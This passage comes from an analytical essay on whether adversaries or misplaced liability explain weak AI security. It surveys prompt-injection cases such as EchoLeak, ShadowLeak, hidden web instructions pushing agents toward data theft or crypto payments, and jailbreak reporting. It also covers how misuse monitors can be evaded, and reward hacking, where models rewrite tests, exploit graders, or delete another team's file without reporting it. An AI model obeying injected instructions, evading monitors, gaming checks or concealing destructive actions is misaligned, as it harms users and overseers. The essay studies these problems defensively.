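However, spammers and malware authors attack machine-learning systems constantly and have more freedom than the papers allowed, so Gilmer and colleagues did not conclude that attackers are rare or weak. The papers exaggerated the danger of one subtle kind of attack and neglected many crude ones. For example, a spammer can draw a new image from scratch, and a malware author can rewrite any part of a program as long as it still works.

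The stop sign example also shows that reliability work can sometimes stop an attacker. Signs blow over in the wind, so a car has to cope with a missing sign even if there are no vandals, and customers and regulators would demand that ability anyway. Reliability work stops an attacker only when the attacker's best option resembles an ordinary accident, and a carefully worded prompt injection usually does not.

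### An opponent who attacks whatever is left

If attackers have ignored a weakness so far, that may be because something else was easier. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) found that a defender protecting several sites against chance should concentrate spending where it has the highest impact, whereas a defender facing a strategic opponent should spread spending to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable site.

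An invented example shows how much the two answers can differ. A disaster would do $100 million of damage at a city's airport or $80 million at its harbour. The city has $6 million to spend on protection, and every $1 million spent on either place reduces the damage there by $10 million. Nine out of ten storms hit the harbour.

| Spending | Average damage from a storm | Damage from an opponent who sees the defences |
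|---|---|---|
| $6 million on the harbour | $28 million | $100 million |
| $4 million on the airport, $2 million on the harbour | $60 million | $60 million |

The record of past storms justifies spending everything on protecting the harbour, and the weather will not change in response. A terrorist who notices the spending will attack the unprotected airport instead. But preparing for a terrorist when storms are the only threat more than doubles the average damage.

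Zhuang and Bier (2007) criticise "all-hazards" planning, which looks for protections that work in every kind of emergency, because it does not explicitly consider how terrorists will respond. An AI company makes a similar mistake if it ranks weaknesses by how often they have caused trouble, because a weakness with no history of attacks may become the easiest one left to exploit after the next repair.

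Whether this reply succeeds depends on the attacker. The terrorist in the example can see both sites and knows which one is weaker, while the thief looking for dogs' names knows neither who is vulnerable nor who has money. The attackers Allodi and Massacci describe move to a new weakness only when they have to, and they choose the one that suits them, which may not be the one that would hurt the defender most.

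AI products bring ordinary criminals somewhat closer to the terrorist's position. An attacker has to guess each person's password separately, but all customers of the same assistant share one model, and an attacker can buy an account and study its weaknesses in private. Careful users therefore no longer do much to protect careless ones, although attackers still have trouble finding the valuable customers, because customers differ in what their assistants can read and do.

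### Prompt injection in real use

Most reports of prompt injection "in the wild" describe researchers' demonstrations or criminals' attempts, which are weaker evidence of harm than an attack with a known victim. The injection that produced the recruiter's flan recipe worked, but it harmed nobody.

The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. The security firm Aim discovered that an outsider could email hidden instructions to an employee, and Copilot would later collect private data and send it to the outsider without the employee clicking anything. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how the attack got past Microsoft's prompt-injection filter and then sent the data out through a Microsoft Teams service that Copilot's security rules allowed.

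Microsoft rated the flaw described in *EchoLeak* 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no attacks that had used it against customers. *EchoLeak*'s subtitle calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is accurate in that the product was real, but does not mean that a criminal stole anyone's data.

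ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, let an attacker steal the contents of a Gmail inbox by hiding an instruction in an email. Researchers reported it in June 2025, and it was fixed by early August. The researchers had demonstrated the attack themselves, so their report was not evidence that anyone had used it against real users. But the stolen data would have left from the service's own computers, so a victim's browser and employer might have had no record of the theft. When victims can't easily find out about an attack, the absence of known victims is weaker evidence that there were none.

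In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within about ten days, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security*. In August, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* described a test that reached real corporate networks. Researchers had found 120 web domains whose guidance for AI agents referred to unclaimed resources, which a criminal could have taken over. Such tests are good evidence that p is above zero for products in use, but they do not measure N.

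#### What the scans found

Scans of the public web give a better idea of how many people are trying. In April 2026, Google reported a search of Common Crawl, an archive that saves two to three billion pages a month. Software looked for typical phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Google's Gemini model then classified the intent of each match, and people checked the results.

Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, or requests that AI systems stay away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but these looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google did not find significant use of the advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025. The archive leaves out most social media, and the search could miss injections with unusual wording.

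Google reported 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025 but did not give the number of cases, so the increase could be from a very low level. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* was less cautious than Google's own report and described the web as filling up with traps for AI agents.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) counts 9,681 pages in the same archive in October 2025. If the count covers a full monthly snapshot, that is about three to five pages per million. Most of the instructions were invisible to human readers, for example because the text was tiny or matched the background. A hidden instruction is not necessarily malicious, since pranks and promotions also work better when visitors cannot see them.

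Some of the injections do come from criminals. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments. Hidden text told any AI system reviewing the advertisement that a compliance team had already approved it. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) describes prompt injection as "actively weaponized", but says that Unit 42's researchers knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a deployed ad checker. They graded each attack's severity by the attacker's intent because they could rarely see whether the attack had worked.

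*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The sites are evidence of attempted theft, but their existence doesn't show that any agent has paid.

#### Tools for sale

Criminals have also begun to sell attack tools. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* (July 2026) found software that hides instructions in emails, PDFs, web pages and calendar invitations, sold by subscription from about $150 a month. The invitations are probably the most worrying, because some calendars add them automatically and an assistant may read them before the user does. Others look less likely to work. In one PDF, the instruction was placed where an AI system might never read it.

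Proofpoint nevertheless concluded that most reporting still came from researchers and that criminals had not changed their methods as much as many security leaders expected. It speculates that this is because deceiving people still works well enough. This explanation is close to Florêncio and Herley's point about easier alternatives, and it is more credible coming from a company that sells protection against such attacks. Sophos, another security company, likewise found that only a limited number of criminals had added generative AI to their tools, though more were advertising for specialists to help them do so.

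So far the evidence fits the objection better than the fourth premise. Attackers apparently exploit prompt injection much less than they could. But this seems to be because they have better options, and that could change quickly. Proofpoint and Google expect more attacks as agents become more capable and more widely used.

### When one success is enough

The worst case matters most when losses are severe, especially if they are irreversible. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent transfer, but nobody can recall a leaked document or a released virus. An attacker who wants to cause destruction may also keep trying long after a thief would have given up.

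The worst case also matters more when an attacker can reuse a successful attack, because a rare failure can then become common. If a criminal finds wording that fools half of all shopping agents, the million attempts in the earlier example cost customers $20 million instead of $80,000. In Jain and colleagues' replays, inputs that beat one model worked on the others only 12% of the time, which suggests a limit on reuse, but a single popular model may have many millions of users.

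Some attacks might spread by themselves. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) reports an experiment by researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL. In a simulated team of six coding agents, harmful instructions passed from one agent to the next through the editable files that agents use to carry information between sessions. If that worked outside a simulation, one success could produce many further attempts without further effort from the attacker.

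Retries are also becoming cheaper. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an autonomous hacking tool that criminals sell to one another and run on stolen access to AI services, so someone else pays for the computation. AI could also do the research on individual victims that made targeted attacks uneconomic, such as finding the names of a million victims' dogs. Attackers would still have costs, because somebody has to turn the access into money.

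Weak detection removes the last obstacle to an attacker causing the worst case. In Florêncio and Herley's formula, a service that stops 99% of frauds cuts an attacker's expected return on a $100 account to $1. Detection has to work before the attack to prevent catastrophic misuse.

These conditions can differ between customers of the same product. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that an attacker who puts effort into each victim needs victims of unusually high and visible value, and that such victims are rare. For example, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. A flaw like EchoLeak might therefore never be worth exploiting against a typical small firm. A company negotiating a large merger would have more reason to worry, because one stolen document could justify months of an attacker's work.

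## Is the opponent the obstacle, or is it who pays for the harm?

When a criminal empties a bank account, either the customer or the bank bears the loss. According to a rival explanation for weak security, who bears the loss matters more than how clever the criminal is. On this view, companies could stop many more attacks, but they leave weaknesses open when someone else pays for the damage.

The best-known evidence comes from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson reports that American banks had much less fraud than banks in those countries and spent less on security.

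Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, the survey behind this comparison, describes how British banks could spend more and do worse. When customers complained of "phantom withdrawals", the banks told them they were lying or mistaken, or that friends or relatives had robbed them. Dishonest bank staff therefore knew they were unlikely to be caught. Most of their thefts appeared at machines near the victim's home, which the banks took as a sign that the customer had been careless. The banks also kept no central record of complaints, so they could not follow patterns of fraud. In 1992 a British minister said errors affected at most two of the three million daily withdrawals. During a lawsuit the estimated rate rose in stages to 1 in 34,000, and Anderson guessed it was 1 in 10,000.

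The American rule did tempt some customers to lie, but this cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year.

Anderson was advising the customers who were suing the British banks, and four countries are a small sample. He also mentions that organised criminals in many countries ignored cash machines for years, and that losses rose dramatically once they began targeting them. Some of the difference between countries may therefore reflect where the criminals were. But opponents alone seem unlikely to explain why the banks that spent more lost more.

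### Buyers who cannot tell good security from bad

Even a customer willing to pay for security may not be able to recognise it. Anderson illustrates this with the economist George Akerlof's example of a used car market, in which 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each are for sale. Only the sellers know which are which. A buyer with an even chance of getting either kind will offer about $2,000. Nobody will sell a $3,000 car at that price, so only bad cars stay on the market. Buyers notice, and the price falls to $1,000. The good cars go unsold, although buyers would have paid $3,000 for a car they knew was good.

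A firm choosing an AI agent is in a similar position. It can try the agent on its own work for a month and count the mistakes, but if nobody attacks the agent during that month, the firm learns almost nothing about how it would cope with an attack. A developer that spends heavily on security will therefore struggle to charge more for its agent. This part of the rival explanation depends on there being an opponent, since buyers can judge reliability from ordinary use much better than they can judge security.

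Anderson and Moore add in *The Economics of Information Security* that the seller often doesn't know how secure its software is either. The same seems true of AI. Nasr and colleagues broke defences whose developers had presumably believed their own reassuring results.

Independent certificates could help, but the party paying for the test may want a lenient test. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating secure products, the seller pays the testing firm, so the seller has a reason to look for the firm that will ask the fewest questions. Anderson and Moore cite a study of certificates that vouched for the trustworthiness of websites. About 3% of all websites were malicious, compared with 8% of those that held a certificate from one large provider.

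They consider the cost of finding a new flaw a reasonable measure of a product's security. FAR.AI's dollar estimates for universal jailbreaks are an attempt at such a measure, and buyers can easily understand them. But the estimates cover only static attacks, so a buyer relying on them could still choose a model that an adaptive adversary can break quickly.

### Sorting failures by opponent and victim

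A buyer who can judge security may still refuse to pay for protecting other people. Anderson repeats an observation by the economist Hal Varian, that someone might spend $100 on software to protect their own computer but not even $1 to stop criminals from using it to attack Amazon. To separate this effect from the effect of an opponent, it helps to sort AI failures by both:

| | No opponent | Opponent |
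|---|---|---|
| **Harm falls mainly on the customer** | Factual errors | Prompt injection |
| **Harm falls mainly on others** | A robotaxi hits a pedestrian | Jailbreaks for misuse |

If opponents are the main obstacle, progress should be good in the left column and poor in the right. If the main obstacle is that developers neglect harm to outsiders, progress should be good in the top row and poor in the bottom. Factual errors and jailbreaks cannot settle the matter because we would expect the same progress on them under either explanation, so the other two cells are more informative.

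Waymo's robotaxis have done well, even at avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, who are not the company's customers. This fits the idea that failures without an opponent are easier to fix, but Waymo also pays for much of the harm it does to strangers, because an injured pedestrian can sue and regulators can take the cars off the road. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects good applicants would be a harder test of the idea. The rejected applicants are not customers, they rarely learn why they were turned down, and an employer who still fills the job may never notice the mistake. Commercial pressure would therefore do little to fix the tool, even though nobody is attacking it.

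Factual errors have become less common in the best models, although some leading models still guess when they don't know. Jailbreaks have become harder where developers have tried hardest to prevent them, as with biological misuse. This somewhat weakens the view that companies neglect harm to outsiders, because a biological attack would mostly hurt people who had never paid for a chatbot. So would the weapons in a case that Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention, in which the terrorist group Boko Haram is reportedly training members to jailbreak AI models. Developers may act to prevent such harm because they fear regulation or disgrace, or because their staff don't want to help kill people.

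### Why prompt injection is the key test

A firm will hesitate to let an agent read its email if any stranger can take the agent over, so developers who want to sell agents have a strong reason to stop prompt injection. OpenAI invested heavily in GPT-Red to combat it, but still expects the problem to last for years. If the only obstacle were that someone else bears the harm, the developers' own incentive should have been enough to solve the problem.

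The test is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Commercial pressure may still be weak because there are few known victims. Buyers cannot easily compare agents' security, and some of the harm falls on outsiders, such as someone whose confidential email leaks from another person's assistant. A customer may also prefer a vulnerable agent that finishes the job to a safer one that often cannot. Agents protected by CaMeL complete fewer tasks, and customers would notice that loss every day.

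These points explain why companies have been slow to adopt restrictive designs, but not why nobody has built an equally flexible agent that resists injection, even though it would sell very well. The opponent and the inability of language models to separate instructions from data explain that much better.

The clearest evidence that the opponent matters comes from Go. The people who tried to repair KataGo had no paying customers to please and could not push the losses onto anyone else, yet new adversaries kept beating it. An opponent can therefore defeat a sincere defender even when bad incentives play no part.

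### Card fraud, where the opponent adapts and losses stay small

Payment cards are the main counterexample to the argument that commercial pressure struggles with security problems. Criminals have attacked them for decades and change their methods constantly, yet fraud takes only a small share of what people spend. These are the latest official or industry-wide rates:

| Cards | Year | Fraud per 100 spent |
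|---|---|---|
| UK cards | 2025 | £0.057 |
| European Economic Area (EEA) cards | 2024 | €0.033 |
| US debit cards from larger issuers | 2023 | $0.176 |

The British rate comes from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), a banking trade body's survey of its members. It has fallen by about a third since 2016, when it was £0.084. The European rate comes from the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the EBA and ECB, the EU's banking regulator and central bank. The American rate comes from the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*. The three rates don't cover quite the same transactions, so small differences between them mean little.

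British criminals responded to each defence much as jailbreakers do. Chips made cards hard to copy, and annual losses from counterfeits fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025. Criminals now mostly use stolen card details to buy things remotely, which accounts for 71% of card losses. Banks began sending customers one-time passcodes to confirm such purchases, so criminals trick people into revealing the codes. The number of card fraud cases has doubled since 2016, but the average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025.

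According to UK Finance, banks stopped £1.33 billion of attempted card fraud in 2025 and failed to stop £595 million, so criminals got about 31% of the money they tried to steal. A prompt-injection defence with a 31% attack success rate would look like a failure in most of the tests that researchers run, but British banks can tolerate a similar rate of card fraud.

They can do so partly because the losses are reversible for the customer. The bank cancels the card and almost always refunds the money. The refund moves the loss to a company that can spread it over a huge number of payments, though it doesn't recover what the thief took.

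Fraud is also common enough to study. The EBA and ECB counted about 17 million fraudulent card payments in 2024, out of 111 billion. That is only about one in 6,500, but it gives banks millions of examples of recent fraud to learn from. A company trying to prevent biological attacks has almost no examples, and it cannot wait for more attacks to happen.

Quick detection limits how long a trick keeps working. A cardholder who sees an unfamiliar purchase will usually complain, so the bank learns that its checks failed. In an investment scam, by contrast, the victim believes the payment is genuine and may not realise otherwise for more than a year. Reported British losses from such scams reached a record £221.5 million in 2025.

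A shopping agent that buys a criminal a gift card would fit fairly well into this system, since the customer would see the charge and the bank could refund it, but the system would not suit an agent that quietly sends out a firm's merger plans.

#### Who bears the losses now

If liability explained everything, the United States should still have the safest cards. Instead, its debit-card fraud rate rose from 7.8 cents per $100 in 2011 to 17.6 cents in 2023. Over the same period, the share of losses borne by the banks that issue the cards fell from 59.8% to 28.3%. Multiplying each rate by each share gives the banks' own losses:

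2011: 7.8 × 0.598 ≈ 4.7 cents per $100

2023: 17.6 × 0.283 ≈ 5.0 cents per $100

The banks' losses barely changed, while the combined losses of shops and cardholders rose from about 3.1 to 12.6 cents. This would fit banks controlling the fraud they paid for and caring less about the rest. But the growth of online shopping could also explain it, because remote purchases are easier to fake and shops often bear the loss.

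American cards have high fraud rates even in person, which online shopping cannot explain. According to a briefing by the Kansas City Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, in-person debit fraud in 2023 cost 14.2 cents per $100 on one type of card network and 5.1 cents on the other. The same briefing gives figures of 1.0 cents for Australia and 0.7 cents for the EEA. Common technical standards probably explain some of the gap. EU law generally requires two separate proofs of identity for electronic payments, and the EBA (2025) reports that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law does not require this, though payments abroad may also be riskier for other reasons.

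### What happened when British banks had to refund scams

A recent change in British rules is a more direct test of the effect of liability than a comparison between countries. Before October 2024, banks had no general obligation to refund customers whom criminals had tricked into sending money. Since then, payment firms have had to refund most of these victims, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. Receiving firms had previously paid almost nothing, although they held the criminals' accounts.

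Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, compares scams from the first year of the rule with those from 2023. Monthly losses through the main instant-payment system were about 21% lower, equivalent to £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their transfers cut that rate by 52% to 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest cut was 23%, and some made no cut.

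Firms with unusually high fraud would probably have improved somewhat anyway, and the rule applied to everyone at once, so there was no comparison group. But payment firms also told Frontier Economics that the rule had led them to strengthen their checks, for example by monitoring incoming payments. Together, this is good evidence that making companies pay can make an adaptive adversary less successful.

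The criminals adapted too. The rule does not cover payments abroad, and losses from international scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, the extra losses cancelled about half of its benefit. Frontier Economics could not tell how much of the increase the rule caused, though most people it interviewed thought criminals were moving to payments the rule didn't cover.

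Another limit is that banks may not be best placed to stop a scam. UK Finance says that 66% of these scams begin online, and complains that technology companies do not have to reimburse anyone. The banks would like to share the bill. But a social network can remove a fraudulent advertisement before anyone sees it, whereas a bank first learns of the scam when the victim tries to pay.

### Defences that cost more than they save

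Even companies that bear every loss will tolerate some attacks. Murdoch and Anderson, in *Security Protocols and Evidence*, point out that banks introduced chips and PINs to control fraud and never expected to eliminate it. A bank has to weigh the fraud it prevents against the money it spends, the honest payments it blocks, and the embarrassment of admitting that its old system was not good enough.

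AI developers make similar trade-offs, because filters refuse some legitimate requests and defences like PIGuard can prevent a good deal of useful work.

An invented example shows how this interacts with liability. A chatbot company has ten million conversations a day and is considering a filter that would wrongly block one in a thousand of them. If each wrong refusal costs it 50 cents in lost business, the filter costs

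10,000 × $0.50 × 365 ≈ $1.8 million a year

Suppose the filter would also prevent $3 million a year of fraud against strangers. It is clearly worth having, but the company will leave it off unless it has to compensate the victims. A second filter that cost another $1.8 million and prevented only $500,000 of fraud would stay off either way, and probably should.

That reasoning works for fraud but works badly for a catastrophe, because a company that caused $1 trillion of damage could not pay for it. The company can lose no more than it owns, so even strict liability would give it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

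### Nowhere to report a jailbreak

Card companies learn about fraud because cardholders complain. Someone who uses a jailbreak to get dangerous information has no reason to report it, so developers depend on outside researchers to report jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how poorly most companies respond to these researchers.

As of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks. To report jailbreaks involving biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, a researcher had to gain admission to a programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even flaws it had already fixed. Both companies judged the severity of each report themselves, using unpublished criteria. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper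 emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Anthropic's channel for hacking jailbreaks is much more open. Anyone can report one without a confidentiality agreement and publish the findings at a time agreed with Anthropic. The company created the channel after the US government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the difference is due more to outside pressure than to the severity of the risk. They have a stake in better reporting, and their evidence here comes from one company. Still, losing access to a market is the kind of cost that the rival explanation predicts a company will respond to.

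Liability could also make reporting worse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a developer may avoid documenting risks because the record could later help a victim prove negligence. The American cash-machine rule avoided this problem because the bank had to refund the customer unless it could prove fraud, which gave it a reason to keep good records. A law that makes AI developers pay only for dangers they knew about could encourage them not to record those dangers, much as British banks did not count complaints.

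### How much each explanation accounts for

FAR.AI's July test helps separate the two explanations. All the models faced the same static attacks, but some were far easier to break than others, so the difference must come from the developers. The developers of the weaker models could have used defences that already existed. Most of the gap between the worst and best protection therefore seems to reflect developers' priorities, which liability could change.

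At the best-defended companies, priorities explain much less of the remaining vulnerabilities. The UK AI Security Institute kept finding jailbreaks in systems whose developers had invested heavily in preventing them, and prompt injection persists even though customers want it gone. The opponent is probably the larger obstacle at these companies, and better incentives would mainly lead to more effort and more restricted products.

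How much that remaining weakness matters depends on the harm. An industry liable for small thefts could probably keep losses low without making its agents hard to fool, as card companies have done. But nobody could refund the victims of a biological attack, the developer could not pay for the damage, and there would not be millions of earlier cases to learn from.

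## What does the distinction imply about which safety work companies will do anyway?

When choosing a safety problem to work on, people outside the AI companies have to consider what the companies would do anyway. The *counterfactual impact* of a piece of work is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If an outside researcher finds a defence that prevents $12 million of fraud a year, and a company would have found it three months later, the researcher's counterfactual impact is about $3 million of prevented fraud, however long the defence stays in use.

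It is tempting to conclude that outsiders should work on security problems because companies struggle with them. But a company can struggle with a problem while spending a fortune on it. Suppose companies spend $100 million a year on stopping prompt injection, and every doubling of that sum prevents another $10 million of harm a year. (These numbers are invented.) An outsider who adds $1 million raises the total by 1%, which is a small fraction of a doubling:

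$10 million × log₂(101/100) ≈ $144,000

Now suppose companies spend only $1 million on a smaller problem, and that doubling this spending would prevent $2 million of harm. The outsider's $1 million doubles the total, so it prevents $2 million of harm, about 14 times as much as it would have prevented if spent on prompt injection.

Companies may also respond to outside research by spending less on their own. If customers demand a certain level of security, a company can stop paying for research that others provide free. If it cuts its spending by 90 cents for every dollar outsiders spend, the gain on prompt injection falls from $144,000 to about $14,000. But an embarrassing public result may lead a company to spend more.

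A more contentious argument is that visible accidents push companies to spend on safety and governments to act, so preventing small accidents may delay the response to larger ones. This seems a poor reason to leave a known weakness unfixed, since accidents hurt people and may not lead to a good law. It is a better reason to avoid work that mainly makes a product look safe.

Companies also leave some easy safety work undone. In August 2026, most leading developers had no proper channel for reporting jailbreaks, though one would cost them almost nothing. The difficulty of safety work is therefore a poor guide to whether companies will do it.

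### What companies publish, and why

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) looked for neglected areas by counting the papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024 on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. Of the 80 papers it found, 39% were about improving human feedback, 24% about understanding models' internal workings, 13% about robustness and 11% about safety evaluations.

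The ten robustness papers don't all concern attackers, because the category covers any work on keeping a system's performance acceptable on unusual inputs, such as an unfamiliar stop sign for a driverless car or a jailbreak for a chatbot. But companies have a good reason to keep research on attacks secret, since publishing it may help attackers. Delaney and colleagues therefore suspected that companies neglect robustness less than the number of papers suggests.

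Because so much work may be unpublished, they also considered three incentives: reputation, regulation and usefulness. All three favour robustness to some extent. Microsoft's reputation suffered when its Bing chatbot adopted an alter ego called Sydney and threatened users. Regulators may require makers of surgical robots or driverless cars to show that their systems work in all plausible conditions. Customers can use a more robust system for higher-stakes jobs, although extra caution sometimes lowers its best performance.

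Most of these examples are reliability problems. Companies also have a commercial reason to prevent prompt injection, since it makes agents harder to sell. Preventing jailbreaks that could help someone build biological weapons does little to make a chatbot more useful, so that work depends more on the other two incentives and on a company's values. Delaney and colleagues left values out of their analysis because they could not tell how values would affect research priorities.

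They named three areas that would probably progress slowly without outside support, and robustness was not among them. The first was multi-agent safety, the study of risks from AI systems interacting with each other, on which they found no papers. The second was safety by design, which includes attempts to prove that a system will behave in certain ways. The third was "model organisms" of misalignment, small models that researchers deliberately make deceptive to study deception. They chose these areas because companies had published little on them and had weak incentives to pursue them.

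The count is more than two years old, and it doesn't show how much the research behind the ten papers cost. Forecasts that companies will neglect something can also go out of date quickly. Since the count, Google researchers have helped design CaMeL and Microsoft has built FIDES, both of which come close to safety by design.

### Betting that models will stay exploitable

FAR.AI made an early case for taking neglect into account in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The essay argued that a moderately resourced attacker could exploit every machine-learning system then in use on non-trivial tasks. It gave rough odds on when this would change, relative to the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the economy:

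| Robustness to attack is solved | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% |
| After transformative AI | 45% |
| Never | 35% |

"Solved" was a fairly low standard. It required only that nobody could practically exploit an AI system to cause a catastrophe, so a problem could count as solved even if an attacker could always trick the system into accepting a slightly worse deal.

The essay recommended research on "fault-tolerant" safety methods over more work on robustness. Fault-tolerant methods would work even if the models involved remained exploitable, and hardly anyone was working on them. Robustness had already received a great deal of attention from researchers, who had made only modest progress. The essay also predicted that companies would eventually spend far more on robustness, and that this spending could rival all of today's spending on information security once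 much of the economy depended on vulnerable AI.

That shift has started. OpenAI has invested heavily in GPT-Red, and Gleave of FAR.AI has become more optimistic about defence. An outsider's marginal contribution to robustness is therefore smaller than in 2023, unless the outsider has an idea the companies lack.

### Catching one request in twenty

Researchers have also disagreed about whether preventing catastrophic misuse requires a robust model at all. A company could instead watch for misuse and intervene before the attacker has enough help. Suppose that building a biological weapon takes 100 harmful answers, and that a monitor has only a 5% chance of noticing each request. The chance that it notices at least one is

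1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

Here the attacker's retry formula favors the defender, who needs to succeed only once against an attacker who has to succeed every time. If the company has checked the user's identity, it can close the account and call the police.

A monitor this weak would also be affordable. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of a million innocent messages a day, and a person needs 15 seconds to check each flagged message, the company pays for about four hours of reading a day. Checking every message by hand would take about 520 people working eight-hour days.

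The calculation assumes that each of the attacker's requests has an independent chance of detection. A monitor could also average 5% by catching every request from one attacker in twenty and none from the other nineteen. In that case, 95% of attackers would get all 100 answers. A universal jailbreak that also fooled the monitor could produce this pattern, so the company has to keep attackers from practising against the monitor and learning what it misses. Even with independent chances, if 200 groups tried, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one got all 100 answers.

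Better robustness would make monitoring cheaper and harder to evade, but a company may be able to prevent most catastrophic misuse without solving robustness first. Hacking is harder to detect because many legitimate programmers ask similar questions, but a company can tolerate missing some requests if each does limited damage. In both cases, much of the work requires access to customers' accounts and messages, so outsiders cannot do it.

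### Training as a search for the grader's mistakes

Some failures involve a search but no human attacker. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader has a flaw, training may teach the model to exploit it and get a high score without doing what the developer wanted. This is called *reward hacking*. For example, a model asked to fix a program might instead rewrite the test that the program fails.

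Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of imperfect graders and found that the kind of error mattered more than how often it occurred. If a grader accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b, a correct answer is more likely to earn a reward than a wrong one by

J = 1 − a − b

As long as J is positive, random mistakes mostly slow the learning down. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which lowered J to 0.2. The model's score on a maths test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. Some models tolerate much less noise, and one collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

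Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger are far more damaging. When researchers made a grader accept wrong answers containing the word "python", the model trained with it solved only 0.6% of arithmetic tasks on one attempt, compared with 85.6% when the grader was correct. In another study, 94% of a model's answers became the phrase "Thought Process:" because the AI model grading them rewarded that phrase alone. Even an error that was rare before training can have this effect, because training makes a model repeat whatever earned a reward.

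This closely resembles the difference between Murphy's computer and Satan's, although nobody intends the failure. But training is a limited adversary, because it can reinforce only what the model stumbles on often enough. Gupta and Joshi describe a flaw that the model never learned to exploit, because doing so was rewarded only half the time. A simple fix may therefore last. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the AI model judging them. The hacking stopped after the developers added a style check.

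A better model can find more flaws in the same grader. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) had AI models look for wrong solutions that would pass the tests on 49 programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 found them for 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 57.8%. Better graders reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a grader that agreed with a reference panel 92% of the time allowed less hacking than a weaker one, but the model being trained still learned to exploit some of the grader's errors.

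In its essay, FAR.AI was most concerned about this kind of failure, because developers increasingly use one AI model to grade or supervise another. An optimistic reply is that the grader only has to be right about the answers the model is currently giving, and people can keep correcting it as those answers change. Weak robustness would then make training more expensive, and companies would pay to improve robustness because a model that games its grader is a worse product.

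The reply is convincing for hacks people recognise, such as empty answers or a rewritten test. It is weaker when the work is too complicated for people to judge, because they may reward the same mistakes the grader does. A model that deliberately worked against its developers would also be an adaptive adversary, since it could observe their checks and change its behaviour in response.

### Cheating that customers notice

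Reward hacking comes from a search, but ordinary customers run into its results. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild collects users' complaints about AI agents. Its front page, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, lists 3,607 reports, and software labelled 217 of them as reward hacking. The reports are unverified and don't come from a random sample of users, so they can't be used to estimate how common reward hacking is. They do show that customers notice when agents misbehave, which gives companies a commercial reason to reduce misbehaviour.

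Some companies have reduced cheating much more than others. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate of the 20 models, at 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report it.

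The estimates are imprecise (the range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but a gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. However, Faisal also reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection. Companies apparently progress on different problems at different speeds, so outsiders should ask which problem each company is neglecting.

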